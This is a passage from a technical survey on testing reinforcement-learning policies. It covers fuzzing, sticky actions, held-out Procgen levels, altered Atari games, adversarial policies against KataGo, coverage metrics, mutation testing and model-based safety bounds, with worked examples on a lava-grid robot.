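| CureFuzz | +48% | +26% | 0% | −13% | +18% | −58% |
| G-Model | +28% | +15% | −2% | −14% | +18% | +3% |
| SeqDivFuzz | −18% | −7% | −2% | −12% | −12% | −79% |
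| QDFuzz | +15% | +31% | −1% | −20% | +22% | −42% |

After retraining, the number of crashes found never rose when the same method supplied the crashes and the test, but it rose in 12 of the 30 cases where the methods differed. For example, retraining on QDFuzz's crashes cut the number that QDFuzz could find by 42%, but MDPFuzz then found 31% more than before. Only the policy retrained on SeqDivFuzz's crashes did better under every test, by 2% to 79%. Kang and colleagues attribute this to the variety of SeqDivFuzz's crashes, which is plausible, although they varied only in terrain.

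Some entries in the table are more reliable than others. SeqDivFuzz found only 85 crashes before retraining, so its increases amount to 13 to 20 extra crashes. QDFuzz found 2,418 crashes before retraining in this experiment but 7,330 in the main comparison, although both experiments ran for 12 hours in the same environment. That difference is larger than any improvement in QDFuzz's column, so the large drops there may partly reflect an unstable count. The other methods' starting counts were also lower here, but by smaller factors. The increases of 26% and 31% under MDPFuzz are more credible because it started from 8,952 crashes, though its count also varies by about 9% between repeats.

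Kang and colleagues also ran each retrained policy on 1,000 random situations that they had set aside before fuzzing. The original policy failed in 16 of them. The policy retrained on QDFuzz's crashes passed 12 of those 16 but failed in 15 others, for a total of 19 failures. The policy retrained on MDPFuzz's crashes failed in only 13 situations, nine of which the original policy had passed. With numbers this small, chance could explain the changes in the totals, but there is no evidence here that the 42% reduction under QDFuzz made the policy safer in ordinary use.

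### When a test becomes training data

A test from outside the training data can indicate how a policy will handle similar situations, because the policy wasn't trained for that test specifically. If the policy passes after retraining on the test, the result doesn't show whether it learned a general lesson or only what to do in that one situation.

The difference is easy to calculate for the lava robot. Suppose a tester finds that the robot often falls into the lava when it follows the direct policy from E3, and the developer retrains the policy until it moves up on that tile. The failure rate from E3 drops from 25% to 5%. But if the policy still moves right on E2, the failure rate from there remains 18%. If the tester only tested E3, the policy would seem five times as safe, although a robot starting one tile further along would fail as often as before.

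Chance can also make a repair look successful when nothing has changed. Suppose a policy fails each of 1,000 test cases with probability 10%. If the tester runs each case once, about 100 will fail. If they rerun only those 100 with the same policy, about 90 will pass. A developer who retrained the policy between the two runs might conclude that retraining fixed 90% of the failures. Repeating each test many times before and after retraining, or rerunning the original policy as a control, would reveal the mistake.

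Running the same fuzzer again is better than repeating the old tests because it generates new ones. However, it still searches for the same kind of weakness that the retraining has just addressed. This is why the diagonal of the table, where no count rose, looks much better than the rest. To check a repair, a tester needs situations that were not used in the repair, such as a random set put aside in advance or the output of a different search method.

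Even a set of situations put aside for testing loses its independence if the developer uses it to choose between repairs. Suppose ten retrained policies all have a true failure rate of 1.6% and fail independently. On 1,000 situations, each fails about 16 times on average, but the best of the ten will typically fail only about 10 times. If the developer picks that one and reports a failure rate of 1%, the improvement comes entirely from the selection. Testing the chosen policy on 1,000 fresh situations would give an estimate of about 1.6%.

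## Tests in changed environments and against opponents

Fuzzers change where an episode starts but not the environment's rules, which may be different when the policy is used. Suppose the lava robot's tiles become wetter, so that it moves as intended only a third of the time and slides to each side a third of the time. The direct policy's failure rate from E3 rises from 25% to 72%. The cautious policy takes longer to cross but still never touches the lava.

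*On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls this a change in dynamics, as opposed to a change in reward. "Zero-shot" means the agent gets no practice in the changed environment before the test.

### Repeating the previous action

The Arcade Learning Environment is a collection of Atari 2600 games that researchers have used to test agents since 2013. The original version was deterministic. Each game started in the same state, and the same actions always had the same result, so an agent could earn a high score by replaying one good sequence of actions without using the images on the screen.

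*Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) shows this with an algorithm called the Brute. It stores every sequence of actions and observations it has tried, follows the best one so far, and occasionally takes a random action to look for a better sequence. In an earlier evaluation, it had beaten the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 games.

Their remedy is called sticky actions. At every time step, the environment ignores the agent's new choice with probability ς and repeats the previous action. With their recommended value of 0.25, the old action runs for exactly k extra frames with probability 0.25^k × 0.75, so the average delay is a third of a frame. (The printed formula swaps the two probabilities, which would make the average delay three frames.) Someone watching the screen can easily cope with a delay of a third of a frame, but a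 memorised sequence that changes action 20 times keeps its exact timing in only 0.3% of runs.

The table compares the Brute with DQN, which learns Q-values from the screen.

| Average score | Brute, deterministic | Brute, sticky | DQN, deterministic | DQN, sticky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
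| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

In the deterministic versions of Asterix and Space Invaders, the Brute scored higher than Sarsa, a second learning method. With sticky actions, the Brute's score fell by about 96% in Asterix and 90% in Space Invaders, while Sarsa's fell by between 1% and 19% across the five games.

These agents also trained with sticky actions, so the table compares two ways of learning under two sets of rules. To find out whether a finished policy has memorised a sequence, a tester should use sticky actions only in the test. Machado and colleagues reproduce an experiment closer to that design, in which an agent that had memorised sequences did much worse under several mild forms of randomness. A version trained with some randomness scored lower in the deterministic games but held up better under randomness.

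A small drop in score is weak evidence of memorisation, because random delays can make a game harder for any player. In *Dopamine* (2018), sticky actions typically lowered the scores of both DQN and a stronger agent, Rainbow, without changing which was better.

Random starting states are a poor substitute for sticky actions, since everything after the start remains deterministic and methods like the Brute still do well. Replacing actions with random ones, as Tappler and colleagues did in Mario, disrupts memorised sequences, but it can also ruin good play. In Q\*bert, one wrong move near the edge of a pyramid loses the agent a life. With sticky actions, the agent can choose to do nothing shortly before it reaches the edge, and that choice will probably take effect in time.

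### Levels held back from training

Sticky actions vary the timing, but the agent still plays the level it trained on. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) introduced the 16 Procgen games, in which a program generates an almost endless supply of levels. The agent trains on some levels and is tested on others. The generalisation gap is the difference between its average scores on the two sets of levels.

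Cobbe and colleagues trained agents on sets of 100 to 100,000 game levels, for 200 million steps each. With small sets, the agents did far better on the training levels than on new ones in almost every game, and closing the gap took as many as 10,000 training levels. The standard test trains agents on 500 levels, near the point where they begin to generalise.

In another experiment, the agents always played the levels in the same order, moving on after each success and starting again from the first level after a failure. This resembles training on an Atari game. In most games, the agents became competent at the first several levels. Randomizing the order showed that they had learned almost nothing about the levels in general.

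Larger networks generalised better in these experiments, so the figure of 10,000 is specific to the networks and training budget used in 2019. But *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* (2023) still describes significant generalisation gaps in all 16 games for agents trained with PPO.

A policy can have a small gap and still be poor. An agent that solves 30% of training levels and 25% of new ones has a smaller gap than one that solves 90% and 70%, but it performs worse on both. The test score also needs a reference point. In the hard version of CoinRun, where the player runs through an obstacle course to a coin, an agent trained with its view blanked out averages 5 of the 10 possible points. An agent that scores 6 is therefore only a fifth of the way from blind play to perfect play. At the top of the scale, Cobbe and colleagues believe that more than 99% of the levels in each game are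 solvable, but they don't guarantee that all of them are. If a policy fails on half a percent of new levels, those levels may be unsolvable.

Held-out levels also share the generator's regularities. In CoinRun, the coin is always at the far right. An agent that learned to run to the far right and ignore the coin would pass any number of new levels. A tester has to place the coin elsewhere to distinguish this agent from one that looks for the coin.

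### Easier versions of familiar games

In the Atari game Pong, the computer-controlled opponent moves its paddle up and down to follow the ball, so its paddle shows roughly where the ball is. Earlier work found that agents use the opponent's paddle to position their own. Maps of which parts of the screen influence the agent don't reveal this reliance, because they highlight the ball and both paddles.

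Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, test for such habits by altering Atari games. The source code isn't public, so their tool, HackAtari, overwrites values in a game's memory while it runs. In their altered Pong, the opponent stands still whenever the ball is moving towards the agent. This makes the game no harder for a player who watches the ball.

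HackAtari offers more than 224 variations of over 33 games. In Freeway, a chicken has to cross a busy road, and in one variation all the cars have stopped. In a variation of Frostbite, the ice blocks, which normally drift, line up and stay still. In variations of Space Invaders, the shields are one or three pixels further to the right, which a person might not notice.

The agents had trained on the original games for 200 million frames, or about 39 days of play at 60 frames per second. Across about 30 variations of 17 games, every type of agent did worse than on the originals. All had trained with sticky actions, so that precaution doesn't prevent the drop.

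To check that the changes made the games easier, Blüml and colleagues recruited about 130 people online. Each practised one original game for 10 to 15 minutes, then played it for 15 minutes and an altered version for another 15. People scored higher on the altered version in 13 of 15 games. IMPALA, an agent that learns from pixels, lost more than half its score on 10 of the 15, and the other pixel-based agents lost even more. SCoBots, agents that extract the objects on the screen and then choose actions with decision trees, lost less than 30% on nine games. But IMPALA's average stayed above the human level even on the altered games, so a large relative drop doesn't always mean poor play.

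The comparison with people has weaknesses that favour the conclusion. Blüml and colleagues picked the 15 variations because most agents did worse on them and they expected people to do better. The figure of 10 in 15 therefore shows that such failures are easy to find, but not how often an arbitrary simplification causes one. People always played the altered version last, after up to half an hour of practice, which may explain part of their improvement. Two of the 15 changes aren't clear simplifications, and people's scores fell only in those two games. One change adds police cars that constantly chase the player while raising the reward for a robbery, and the other gives Ms Pac-Man a new maze.

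According to Blüml and colleagues, the drops show that agents choose the right actions for the wrong reasons. The evidence is strongest in Pong, where the change removes one specific cue that the agent was suspected of using. In Freeway, an agent might fail simply because it has never seen a road full of stationary cars. Such a failure is still a weakness, but it doesn't show that the agent relied on a particular shortcut.

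Scores can also fall because the change removes a way to earn points. In Kangaroo, the player rescues a young kangaroo and also earns points by punching monkeys. One variation removes the monkeys. An agent could then rescue the young kangaroo as often as before and still score less, so a tester should count rescues as well as points.

Other researchers have since used HackAtari to test new designs. *Combining Pre-Trained Models for Enhanced Feature Representation in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) covers all 25 combinations of five paddle colours and five block colours in Breakout. *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains agents on 13 original games, with five seeds each, and tests them on altered versions. The suite may become less useful as it grows more popular, because developers could end up fitting their agents to its particular changes, as Blüml and colleagues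 warn.

### Changing what the policy observes

A tester can also leave the world as it is and give the policy a false picture of it. The tool Gimitest does this by wrapping the two functions that most simulators provide, one that starts an episode and one that carries out a step. Gross and colleagues describe what happens at each step:

1. The tester's code can change the environment, for example by increasing gravity.
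2. It can check the current state and the action the policy has chosen.
3. The simulator carries out the action.
4. The tester's code can check the result.
5. It can change the environment again, or alter the observation before the policy receives it.

Suppose a spaceship is 100 metres above the ground. At the fifth point, the tester can change the altitude reading to 120 metres, and the policy may then fire the engine too late. The ship is still at 100 metres, and the check at the fourth point uses the true reading. If the tester moved the ship up by 20 metres instead, firing later would be correct.

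Gross and colleagues use the tool to attack a Mountain Car policy with the fast gradient sign method. It changes the observation o to

o′ = o + ε · sign(∇ₒL)

where L is a loss that grows as the policy moves away from its currently preferred action. The gradient ∇ₒL gives the direction in which each input number has to change to increase this loss, and ε is the size of the change. The attack needs access to the network's internals. It changed the policy's action mostly near the start and while the car was building up momentum to leave the valley. A changed action isn't yet a failed run, though, since the car may only lose a moment. To measure the damage, a tester has to let the episode finish and count how often the car misses its deadline.

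Gross and colleagues treat random noise as a special kind of attack, because noise and attacks both reveal sensitivity to particular inputs. But an attack can be much stronger than noise of the same size. Suppose a policy prefers one action to another by a margin that depends equally on each of n inputs. If an attacker shifts every input by ε in the harmful direction, the total effect is n times that of one shift. If the directions are random, most of the shifts cancel out, and the total effect is typically only √n times that of one shift.

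Mountain Car has two inputs, so the attack is about 1.4 times as strong as random noise of the same size, and the noise shifts both inputs in the harmful direction a quarter of the time. A Mario agent has 28,224 inputs, which makes the attack 168 times as strong as the noise. Real networks aren't this simple, but the calculation shows why a policy that reads images could withstand any realistic amount of camera noise and still change its action after a deliberate alteration too faint to see.

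Tests with noise measure average robustness to likely changes, while attacks measure robustness to the worst change within some limit. The lava robots can differ on these measures as well. If an opponent decides when the robot slips and in which direction, the direct robot falls into the lava on its first step. The cautious robot never falls in, but the opponent can keep it on E3 forever by pushing it against the end wall on every step. With random slips, the cautious robot reaches the goal every time.

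### Opponents trained to win

In a two-player game, a tester can choose the worst case without tampering, because the opponent is part of the environment. For example, Gimitest can fix an opponent's opening move. In one test of two policies for Connect Four, where players drop coins into a grid with seven columns, the second player won every game after four of the first player's openings and lost every game after the other three. A tester can easily check seven openings one by one, but the board game Go has about 10^172 possible positions, so the tester has to search for an opponent instead.

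Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained opponents to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo learned by playing against itself. Before each move, it uses its network to explore possible continuations, and it plays better the more positions it visits. At 4,096 visits per move, it is much stronger than the best human players.

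The attackers trained a second network, the adversary, in games against a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary learned only from its own moves, so that it would exploit KataGo rather than imitate it. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. This requires running the network on chosen positions, but not access to its weights. The adversary trained first against early, weak versions of KataGo, then against stronger ones as it started to win.

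The first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that prevented such passes, and the adversary lost all 1,000 of its next games.

Researchers trained another adversary against the protected version of KataGo, using about 14% as much computation as KataGo's own training. The adversary lured KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. It won all 1,048 games against the protected version playing without search, and 97.3% of 1,000 games against the ordinary version searching with 4,096 visits per move. When KataGo used 10 million visits, which can take over an hour per move, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games, with a 95% interval of about 58% to 84%.

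KataGo beats professionals and this adversary beats KataGo, but human amateurs beat the adversary, so playing strength isn't a single scale on which the higher-ranked player always wins. KataGo's estimate of its own chance of winning also gave no warning, typically staying above 99% until shortly before the capture, often until the move before.

KataGo had been public since 2019, and Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited the weakness, so in ordinary play KataGo had lost very few games because of it. But once the method was known, a Go expert on the team learned it from the game records and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without help from a computer. Average results against ordinary opponents are therefore a poor guide to results against an opponent who knows of a weakness.

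### Defending against a known attack

KataGo's developer responded by starting 0.08% of its training games from positions where the ring attack was under way. The old adversary then lost all 50 games against a newer version at only 32 visits. But after further training against protected versions, the adversary won 47% of games at 4,096 visits, again by capturing rings.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence over a longer period and tried two others. In one, they alternated between training an adversary and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. In the other, they built a new Go program with a vision transformer instead of a convolutional network like KataGo's, to see whether the convolutional network caused the vulnerability. They then trained new adversaries against each program.

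| Defence | Visits by the defender | Games won by a new adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Training on ring positions, December 2023 version | 512 | 91% |
| Training on ring positions, May 2024 version | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence, first adversary | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence, second adversary | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence, second adversary | 4,096 | 4% |
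| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The adversary in the top row used a new trick, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones. The others captured rings of different shapes. People find these rings about equally easy to defend against, but the networks' defences didn't carry over from one shape to the next.

The fall from 81% to 4% shows that a win rate means little unless the defender's search budget is also reported. The defences made attacks harder and increased the computation they required, but the second adversary in the table still needed less than 5% of the computation used for the program it beat.

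The old adversary's record against a defended program is misleading because developers trained the program against that adversary, much as they might retrain a policy on the crashes from one fuzzer. A new adversary is a fairer test, although its failure to win wouldn't prove that the program is safe. In the nine rounds, some adversaries did poorly against the version they trained on, yet the last adversary could beat every version. Tseng and colleagues conclude that the earlier adversaries had probably got stuck in training.

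Training an opponent also takes a lot of compute. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) presents MADRID, a method that needs less. It searches directly for game settings in which a policy does badly, without training an opponent.

### When the altered test is unfair

The Go adversaries could only place stones or pass, so every position they reached could occur in a real game. Other attacks lack this guarantee. Wang and colleagues discuss one that adds two chosen moves to the board, after which KataGo plays badly. KataGo's network also receives the recent moves as input, and these now include a poor move attributed to KataGo. An attacker who could force moves on KataGo would not need this attack, because they could make it resign.

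Altered observations raise the same problem. The Mario agents see four consecutive images, and a tester who edits one of them can create a movement that the game never produces. Whether the test is fair depends on where the images come from in use, since a faulty camera on a robot might produce such a sequence but nothing inside a game could.

Opponents can be unfair even when they follow the rules. In a cooperative game, an adversary whose goal is to lower its partner's score can refuse to play. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) describes such an adversary, which collected no coins in a coin-collecting game. Every policy under test scored zero, so the scores didn't distinguish good partners from bad ones. An adversary restricted to rational play exposed a real weakness. One policy relied on both players passing clockwise whenever they were in each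 other's way. When its partner followed a different convention, each player waited for the other to move.

A change can also turn a mistake into the right choice. If a tester replaces all the lava with wall, the direct policy takes the quickest route and never fails, but this is no evidence that it has become more careful. The altered Pong does the reverse and turns a successful strategy into a mistake. Following the opponent's paddle worked under the original rules, so losing to a motionless opponent doesn't reveal a fault in how the policy plays the original game. The loss does show that the policy's score depends on how that one opponent moves, which matters if the policy will ever face another.

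## What passing a test suite can show

The more likely a bad policy is to fail a test suite, the stronger the evidence a pass gives that a policy is good.

The training method produces the cautious policy in 70% of training runs and the direct policy in 30%. A tester who doesn't know which policy a robot has starts it ten times from E3. A robot with the direct policy passes all ten runs only 5% of the time, so ten passes reduce the probability that this robot has the direct policy from 30% to about 2%. Ten passes from B1 would have reduced it only to 28%, because a robot with the direct policy passes all ten of those runs 89% of the time.

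If a tester draws situations at random from normal use, a number of runs without a failure puts a statistical upper limit on the failure rate, whatever the policy. A suite built from boundary states or by a fuzzer isn't a random sample of normal use, so the limit applies only to the suite. The tester then needs another reason to believe that a bad policy would have failed. Researchers have looked for one in coverage measures, deliberately planted faults and calculations on a model of the environment.

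### Coverage of states and actions

In ordinary software, coverage is the share of a program's lines or branches that run during the tests. Tests can't reveal a bug in a line they never run, though even full coverage doesn't prove a program correct.

A policy has no lines to count, so testers count something else. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025), a survey of 89 studies, lists only two that define coverage specifically for deep reinforcement learning. One of them, by Shi and colleagues, counts states and actions:

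- For state coverage, the tester takes the range that each state variable had during training, divides it into k equal sections and calculates the share of sections that the tests reach.
- For action coverage, the tester does the same with the actions.
- For state-action coverage, the tester divides the number of different state-action pairs in the tests by the number of possible pairs.

How much of the state space a test suite covers depends on whether the tester counts variables separately or in combination. Cart Pole has four state variables: the position and speed of the cart, and the angle and rotation speed of the pole. If the tester divides each variable's range into ten sections, the suite has 40 sections to reach when variables are counted separately, 600 combinations when they are counted in pairs, and 10,000 when all four are counted together. A suite could reach all 40 sections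 and still miss almost every dangerous combination, such as a cart near the edge with the pole leaning outwards.

Counting every combination of input sections isn't feasible for a policy that reads images. A Mario agent has 28,224 inputs, and if each is split into only two sections, the number of combinations has almost 8,500 digits. Counting only pairs of inputs still gives about 1.6 billion cells, and we would learn little about the game from most of them.

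The ranges also come from training, so a suite can score 100% without including any situation that is new to the agent. Some cells may also be impossible to reach, such as one in which a spaceship rests on the ground at full speed. A score of 60% could therefore mean that the suite is poor or that the other 40% of the cells can't be reached.

Full state coverage is weak evidence even where a tester can achieve it. A suite that starts the direct robot once on each of the six tiles reaches every state of the lava grid. Given the robot's exact failure rates, there is about a 50% chance that all six runs pass. The tester would then have full state coverage and no failures, even though the robot burns in a quarter of its crossings from E3. State coverage counts a tile as tested after one visit, but in a random environment one visit gives little evidence of how often the robot fails from that tile.

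State-action coverage has a different flaw. A deterministic policy picks one action per state, so the robot can never score above 25%, however thorough the suite. A robot that acted at random would score much higher. *Assessing behaviour coverage in a multi-agent system simulation for autonomous vehicle testing* (2025) found that, among agents that populate a driving simulation, random ones had by far the highest action coverage and those that only reacted to nearby objects had the lowest. Varied actions were useful there because the agents were meant to challenge a vehicle, but in a policy under test they may just be a sign of bad training.

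Coverage is more useful for finding gaps. If no test brings the cart near the left edge, passing every test gives no evidence about how the policy behaves there, and the tester knows to add one that does. Kusari (2020), in *Assessing and Accelerating Coverage in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, raised a similar concern about training. Developers rely on random exploration to cover the state space, but this can leave gaps when the space has many dimensions, and Kusari proposed a measure to detect them.

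### Coverage of neurons

A tester with access to the network can instead measure neuron coverage, the share of neurons that the tests activate. A neuron counts as active if its output exceeds a threshold, such as 0.5, for at least one test input. The tool DeepXplore introduced the measure in 2017 by analogy with statement coverage, the share of a program's statements that its tests execute.

Neuron coverage is only loosely analogous to statement coverage. A statement in a program performs the same operation whenever it runs, but the effect of a neuron depends on what the other neurons are doing. In a layer of ten neurons, one input might activate the first five and another the last five. These two tests give the layer 100% coverage, although they produce only two of its 1,024 possible on-off patterns.

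Trujillo, Linares-Vásquez and colleagues (2020), in *Does Neuron Coverage Matter for Deep Reinforcement Learning?*, examined neuron coverage in two DQN agents with different network architectures for Mountain Car. Each agent was trained for five rounds of 1,000 episodes. After each training episode in which the car reached the top, the researchers ran 20 test episodes. They recorded the share of neurons active at a given step and the cumulative share that had been active at least once.

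| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Average cumulative coverage in training | 95% | 86% |
| Test episodes | 37,260 | 74,240 |
| Test episodes in which the car reached the top | 42% | 77% |
| Correlation of coverage at single steps with reward | −0.06 | −0.56 |

The model with the higher training coverage succeeded less often. For Model A, coverage and reward were practically unrelated, and for Model B, higher coverage was associated with lower reward. On the graphs, coverage of the last layer seemed to follow the reward, but the correlations for individual layers were also negative or close to zero.

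Trujillo and colleagues attribute the negative correlation to exploration. An agent that tries many actions activates many neurons, but most of those actions don't help the car. The agents began with purely random actions, but the chance of a random action fell by 5 percentage points after each episode, to a minimum of 1%. It would have reached that minimum after about 20 of the 1,000 episodes, so something else that changes during training, such as the weights, probably contributed too.

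The experiment also measured reward, not the number of faults a suite finds. A suite with high neuron coverage might expose many faults by putting the agent in situations where it earns little reward. The negative correlation therefore doesn't settle whether neuron coverage is a good way to choose tests.

*Bridging the Gap Between Models in RL* (2024) compares several test suites for an agent that plays *Super Mario Bros.* by the failures they detect and the neurons they activate. It reports that carefully selecting test cases led to more detected failures but did not necessarily produce high neuron coverage. A tester who ranked these suites by neuron coverage could therefore have passed over one that detected more failures.

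Studies of other neural networks also cast doubt on neuron coverage. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2022) revisits experiments by Yan and colleagues in which a coverage-driven method found fewer defects than a gradient-based one and improved the network's robustness less. With image classifiers, deliberately raising neuron coverage can produce less natural inputs that reveal fewer defects. *Curiosity-Driven Testing for Sequential Decision-Making Process* (2025) concludes from such studies that neuron coverage may not be effective for generating tests of policies. Coverage of state sequences hasn't guided fuzzing much better, since Mazouni and Gotlieb found that MDPFuzz did at least as well without it.

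The direct evidence on policies so far covers only two small networks on one control task and one agent type in one video game. But none of it supports trusting a test result with no failures because of a high neuron count.

### Planting faults on purpose

Mutation testing measures more directly whether a suite would catch a bad policy. In ordinary software, a tester makes a small change to the program, such as replacing a plus sign with a minus, and reruns the tests on the changed program, called a mutant. If at least one test fails, the suite has exposed the mutant. If all the tests pass, the suite would also have missed that mistake in the real program. The mutation score is the share of mutants that the suite exposes.

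A tester can create a mutant of a trained policy by damaging it, for example by adding noise to its weights or removing a neuron. In the robot's case, the tester can change one entry in the cautious policy so that the robot moves right on E3 instead of up. The mutant falls into the lava in 11% of runs from E3 but in only 0.14% of runs from E1. Thirty runs from E3 would include at least one fall 97% of the time, compared with 4% for thirty runs from E1. Passing a suite confined to E1 therefore doesn't establish how the robot behaves on E3.

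Mutating a policy by adding random noise to its trained weights takes little compute because it needs no retraining. However, real faults rarely take this form. They usually come from mistakes in the training program, such as giving the reward the wrong sign, storing the wrong next state, or stopping exploration too early. To imitate these faults, the tester plants the mistake in the program and trains new policies with it.

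Stack Overflow questions and GitHub bug reports record mistakes that programmers really make. Mutation tools modelled on such mistakes have distinguished strong from weak test scenario generators, on tasks with discrete or continuous actions, for agents trained with DQN, PPO and two other algorithms. This is a sensible check on the tools, because a mutation score that was the same for a strong and a weak suite would be useless. Much of the improvement over an earlier tool came from fault types added after a fresh review of what goes wrong in reinforcement learning.

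### When is a mutant exposed?

One failed test is usually enough to distinguish a modified version of ordinary software from the original, because the original passes that test every time. A single failure isn't enough for a training program, because the original may also produce a policy that fails.

A planted mistake might reverse the odds for the lava robot, so that the original program produces the cautious policy in 70% of training runs and the damaged one in only 30%. If the tester trains one robot with each program, the damaged program produces the worse robot only 49% of the time (0.7 × 0.7). In the other comparisons, the two robots are the same kind or the damaged program produces the better one. Even a change with no effect would seem harmful in 21% of such comparisons (0.7 × 0.3).

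The tester therefore has to train several policies with each program, run the suite on all of them and compare the results with a statistical test. "Exposed" then means that the difference is too large to put down to chance. The number of policies needed depends on the suite. If the suite is ten runs from E3 and a single fall counts as a fail, the original program's robots fail 28% of the time and the damaged program's robots 66%. By the usual formula, about 24 robots per program are enough to detect this difference in 80% of experiments. If the ten runs start from B1, the rates are 3% and 7%, and the tester needs about 430 robots per program.

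With 24 robots per program, the suite from E3 would usually expose the mutant and the suite from B1 would usually miss it. With 430 robots per program, both would probably expose it. A mutation score therefore depends on both the suite and the number of training runs, and training more policies can raise it without improving the test cases. Two scores are comparable only if the number of training runs was the same.

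Training 20 mutants 24 times each, plus the original program 24 times, takes 504 runs. At a day per run, about what some of the Mario agents needed, that is well over a year of computing. False alarms are also a problem, because a tester who uses a 5% significance level on 40 changes that make no difference will wrongly flag two of them on average.

Some mutants should survive because they are harmless. If the planted change raises the penalty for lava from 1 to 2, training may produce the cautious policy just as often as before, and then no suite should report a difference. Software testers call this an equivalent mutant. A tester can't easily distinguish one from a harmful mutant that the suite is too weak to expose. A mutant that also survives a much larger suite is more likely to be harmless, but this doesn't prove that it is.

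Even a perfect score would have limits. The mutants differ from the original because of planted mistakes, but the original program produces the direct policy in 30% of runs without any mistake in its code. Because the comparison uses the original as its standard, it can't detect a weakness shared by every policy, damaged or not. If both programs always produced robots that fail from B3, a suite could expose every other mutant without revealing that weakness. A high score makes a clean result more convincing for the kinds of damage the tester thought of planting.

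### Bounds from a model

A tester with a complete MDP of the environment doesn't need to guess which faults are typical. Pranger and colleagues calculate what the best and worst possible policies would achieve, and query the real policy only in states where its choice affects the outcome.

The tester first states a requirement, for example that the agent must avoid lava for the next n steps with a probability of at least δ. For each state s, the algorithm then calculates two estimates:

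- The optimistic estimate, e_opt(s), is the highest probability of staying safe that any policy can achieve from s.
- The pessimistic estimate, e_pes(s), is the lowest probability that any policy can achieve from s.

The value for the policy under test must lie between e_pes(s) and e_opt(s). If e_pes(s) is at least δ, the policy is safe starting from s even if it makes the worst choice everywhere. If e_opt(s) is below δ, the policy fails the requirement starting from s even if it makes the best choices. Otherwise, the result is inconclusive.

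To decide where to query the policy, the algorithm calculates how much a single decision matters. The value of action a in state s, assuming the best possible play afterwards, is

e_opt(s, a) = Σ P(s, a, s′) · e_opt(s′)

where the sum runs over all possible next states s′. The importance of s is the difference between its best and worst action on this measure:

rank(s) = max over a, a′ of [e_opt(s, a) − e_opt(s, a′)]

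The algorithm then repeats these steps:

1. Calculate both estimates for every state.
2. Record which states are now safe and which fail.
3. Stop if the two estimates are close together in every state, or if the test budget has run out.
4. Rank the states and query the policy for its action in the m most important ones.
5. Delete all other actions in those states from the model and return to the first step.

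Each answer removes possibilities, so the pessimistic estimate can only rise and the optimistic one can only fall. If the algorithm queried every state, only one possible action would remain in each, and the two estimates would be equal.

The table shows four states with two actions each and a threshold of 0.95. For simplicity, the probability of staying safe after each action is known exactly.

| State | Safety of the two actions | Importance | Verdict before any query |
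|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.99 and 0.70 | 0.29 | Open |
| B | 0.98 and 0.97 | 0.01 | Safe |
| C | 0.60 and 0.30 | 0.30 | Fails |
| D | 0.955 and 0.945 | 0.01 | Open |

The tester has to check A. If the policy picks the action with 0.99, the pessimistic estimate rises from 0.70 to 0.99, and A is safe. If it picks the action with 0.70, the optimistic estimate drops to 0.70, and A fails. In B, even the worse action is above the threshold, so the tester does not need to check B.

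C and D show that a state's importance isn't quite the same as its need for a check. C ranks above A, although C fails whatever the answer. The query may still be useful, because a policy that picks the worse action in C also makes the states that lead there more dangerous. In D, the answer would decide the verdict, but the two estimates differ by only 0.01. In their experiments, Pranger and colleagues stop querying once the largest difference is below 0.05, so a state like D can remain undecided.

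On the lava grid, when safety must be certain (δ = 1), the ranking immediately picks out the three edge tiles. Moving down from those tiles usually ends in the lava, while moving up never does. On the back row, every action has an optimistic value of 1, because a robot that slips down to the edge could move back up.

Three queries are therefore enough for the cautious robot, but the direct robot needs six. It chooses "right" on all three edge tiles, and their optimistic estimates fall to between 0.76 and 0.90, so they fail. This changes the ranking, because landing on the edge is now dangerous and it matters whether the robot risks slipping down from the back row. The algorithm queries the back-row tiles next, finds that the robot chooses "right" there too, and marks them as failing. Pranger and colleagues point out that the unsafe region grows outwards from a hazard in this way until it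 includes every state from which the policy is unsafe.

The verdicts depend on the threshold δ. If δ were 0.95 instead of 1, the direct robot would pass when it starts from B1 or B2, where its probability of staying safe is about 0.99 and 0.97 respectively, and fail from the other four tiles.

### From a small grid to a ski slope

Pranger and colleagues first tried the method on a seven-by-seven grid with lava surrounded by slippery tiles. The agent can face four directions, so there are 196 states. They trained two policies with DQN, one with episodes that always started from the same state and the other with episodes that started from random states. The requirement was never to enter the lava.

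For the policy trained from a fixed start, the algorithm needed 33 queries over five rounds. It found 145 states safe and 51 failing, and left none undecided. Some of the 51 may not reflect a flaw in the policy, because the total includes states from which no policy can guarantee safety. For the policy trained from random starts, the algorithm needed only one round to prove it safe from every state where safety was possible. The first agent probably had little experience of some parts of the grid because it always started in the same place.

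Pranger and colleagues compared this with a version that used the same bounds but queried states at random. That version had to query almost all of the 196 states instead of 33, and took 26 seconds instead of 12. Querying a network takes a fraction of a second, so the queries accounted for very little of either total, and fewer queries save time mainly by reducing the number of rounds. The difference would be much greater if each query meant setting up a physical robot.

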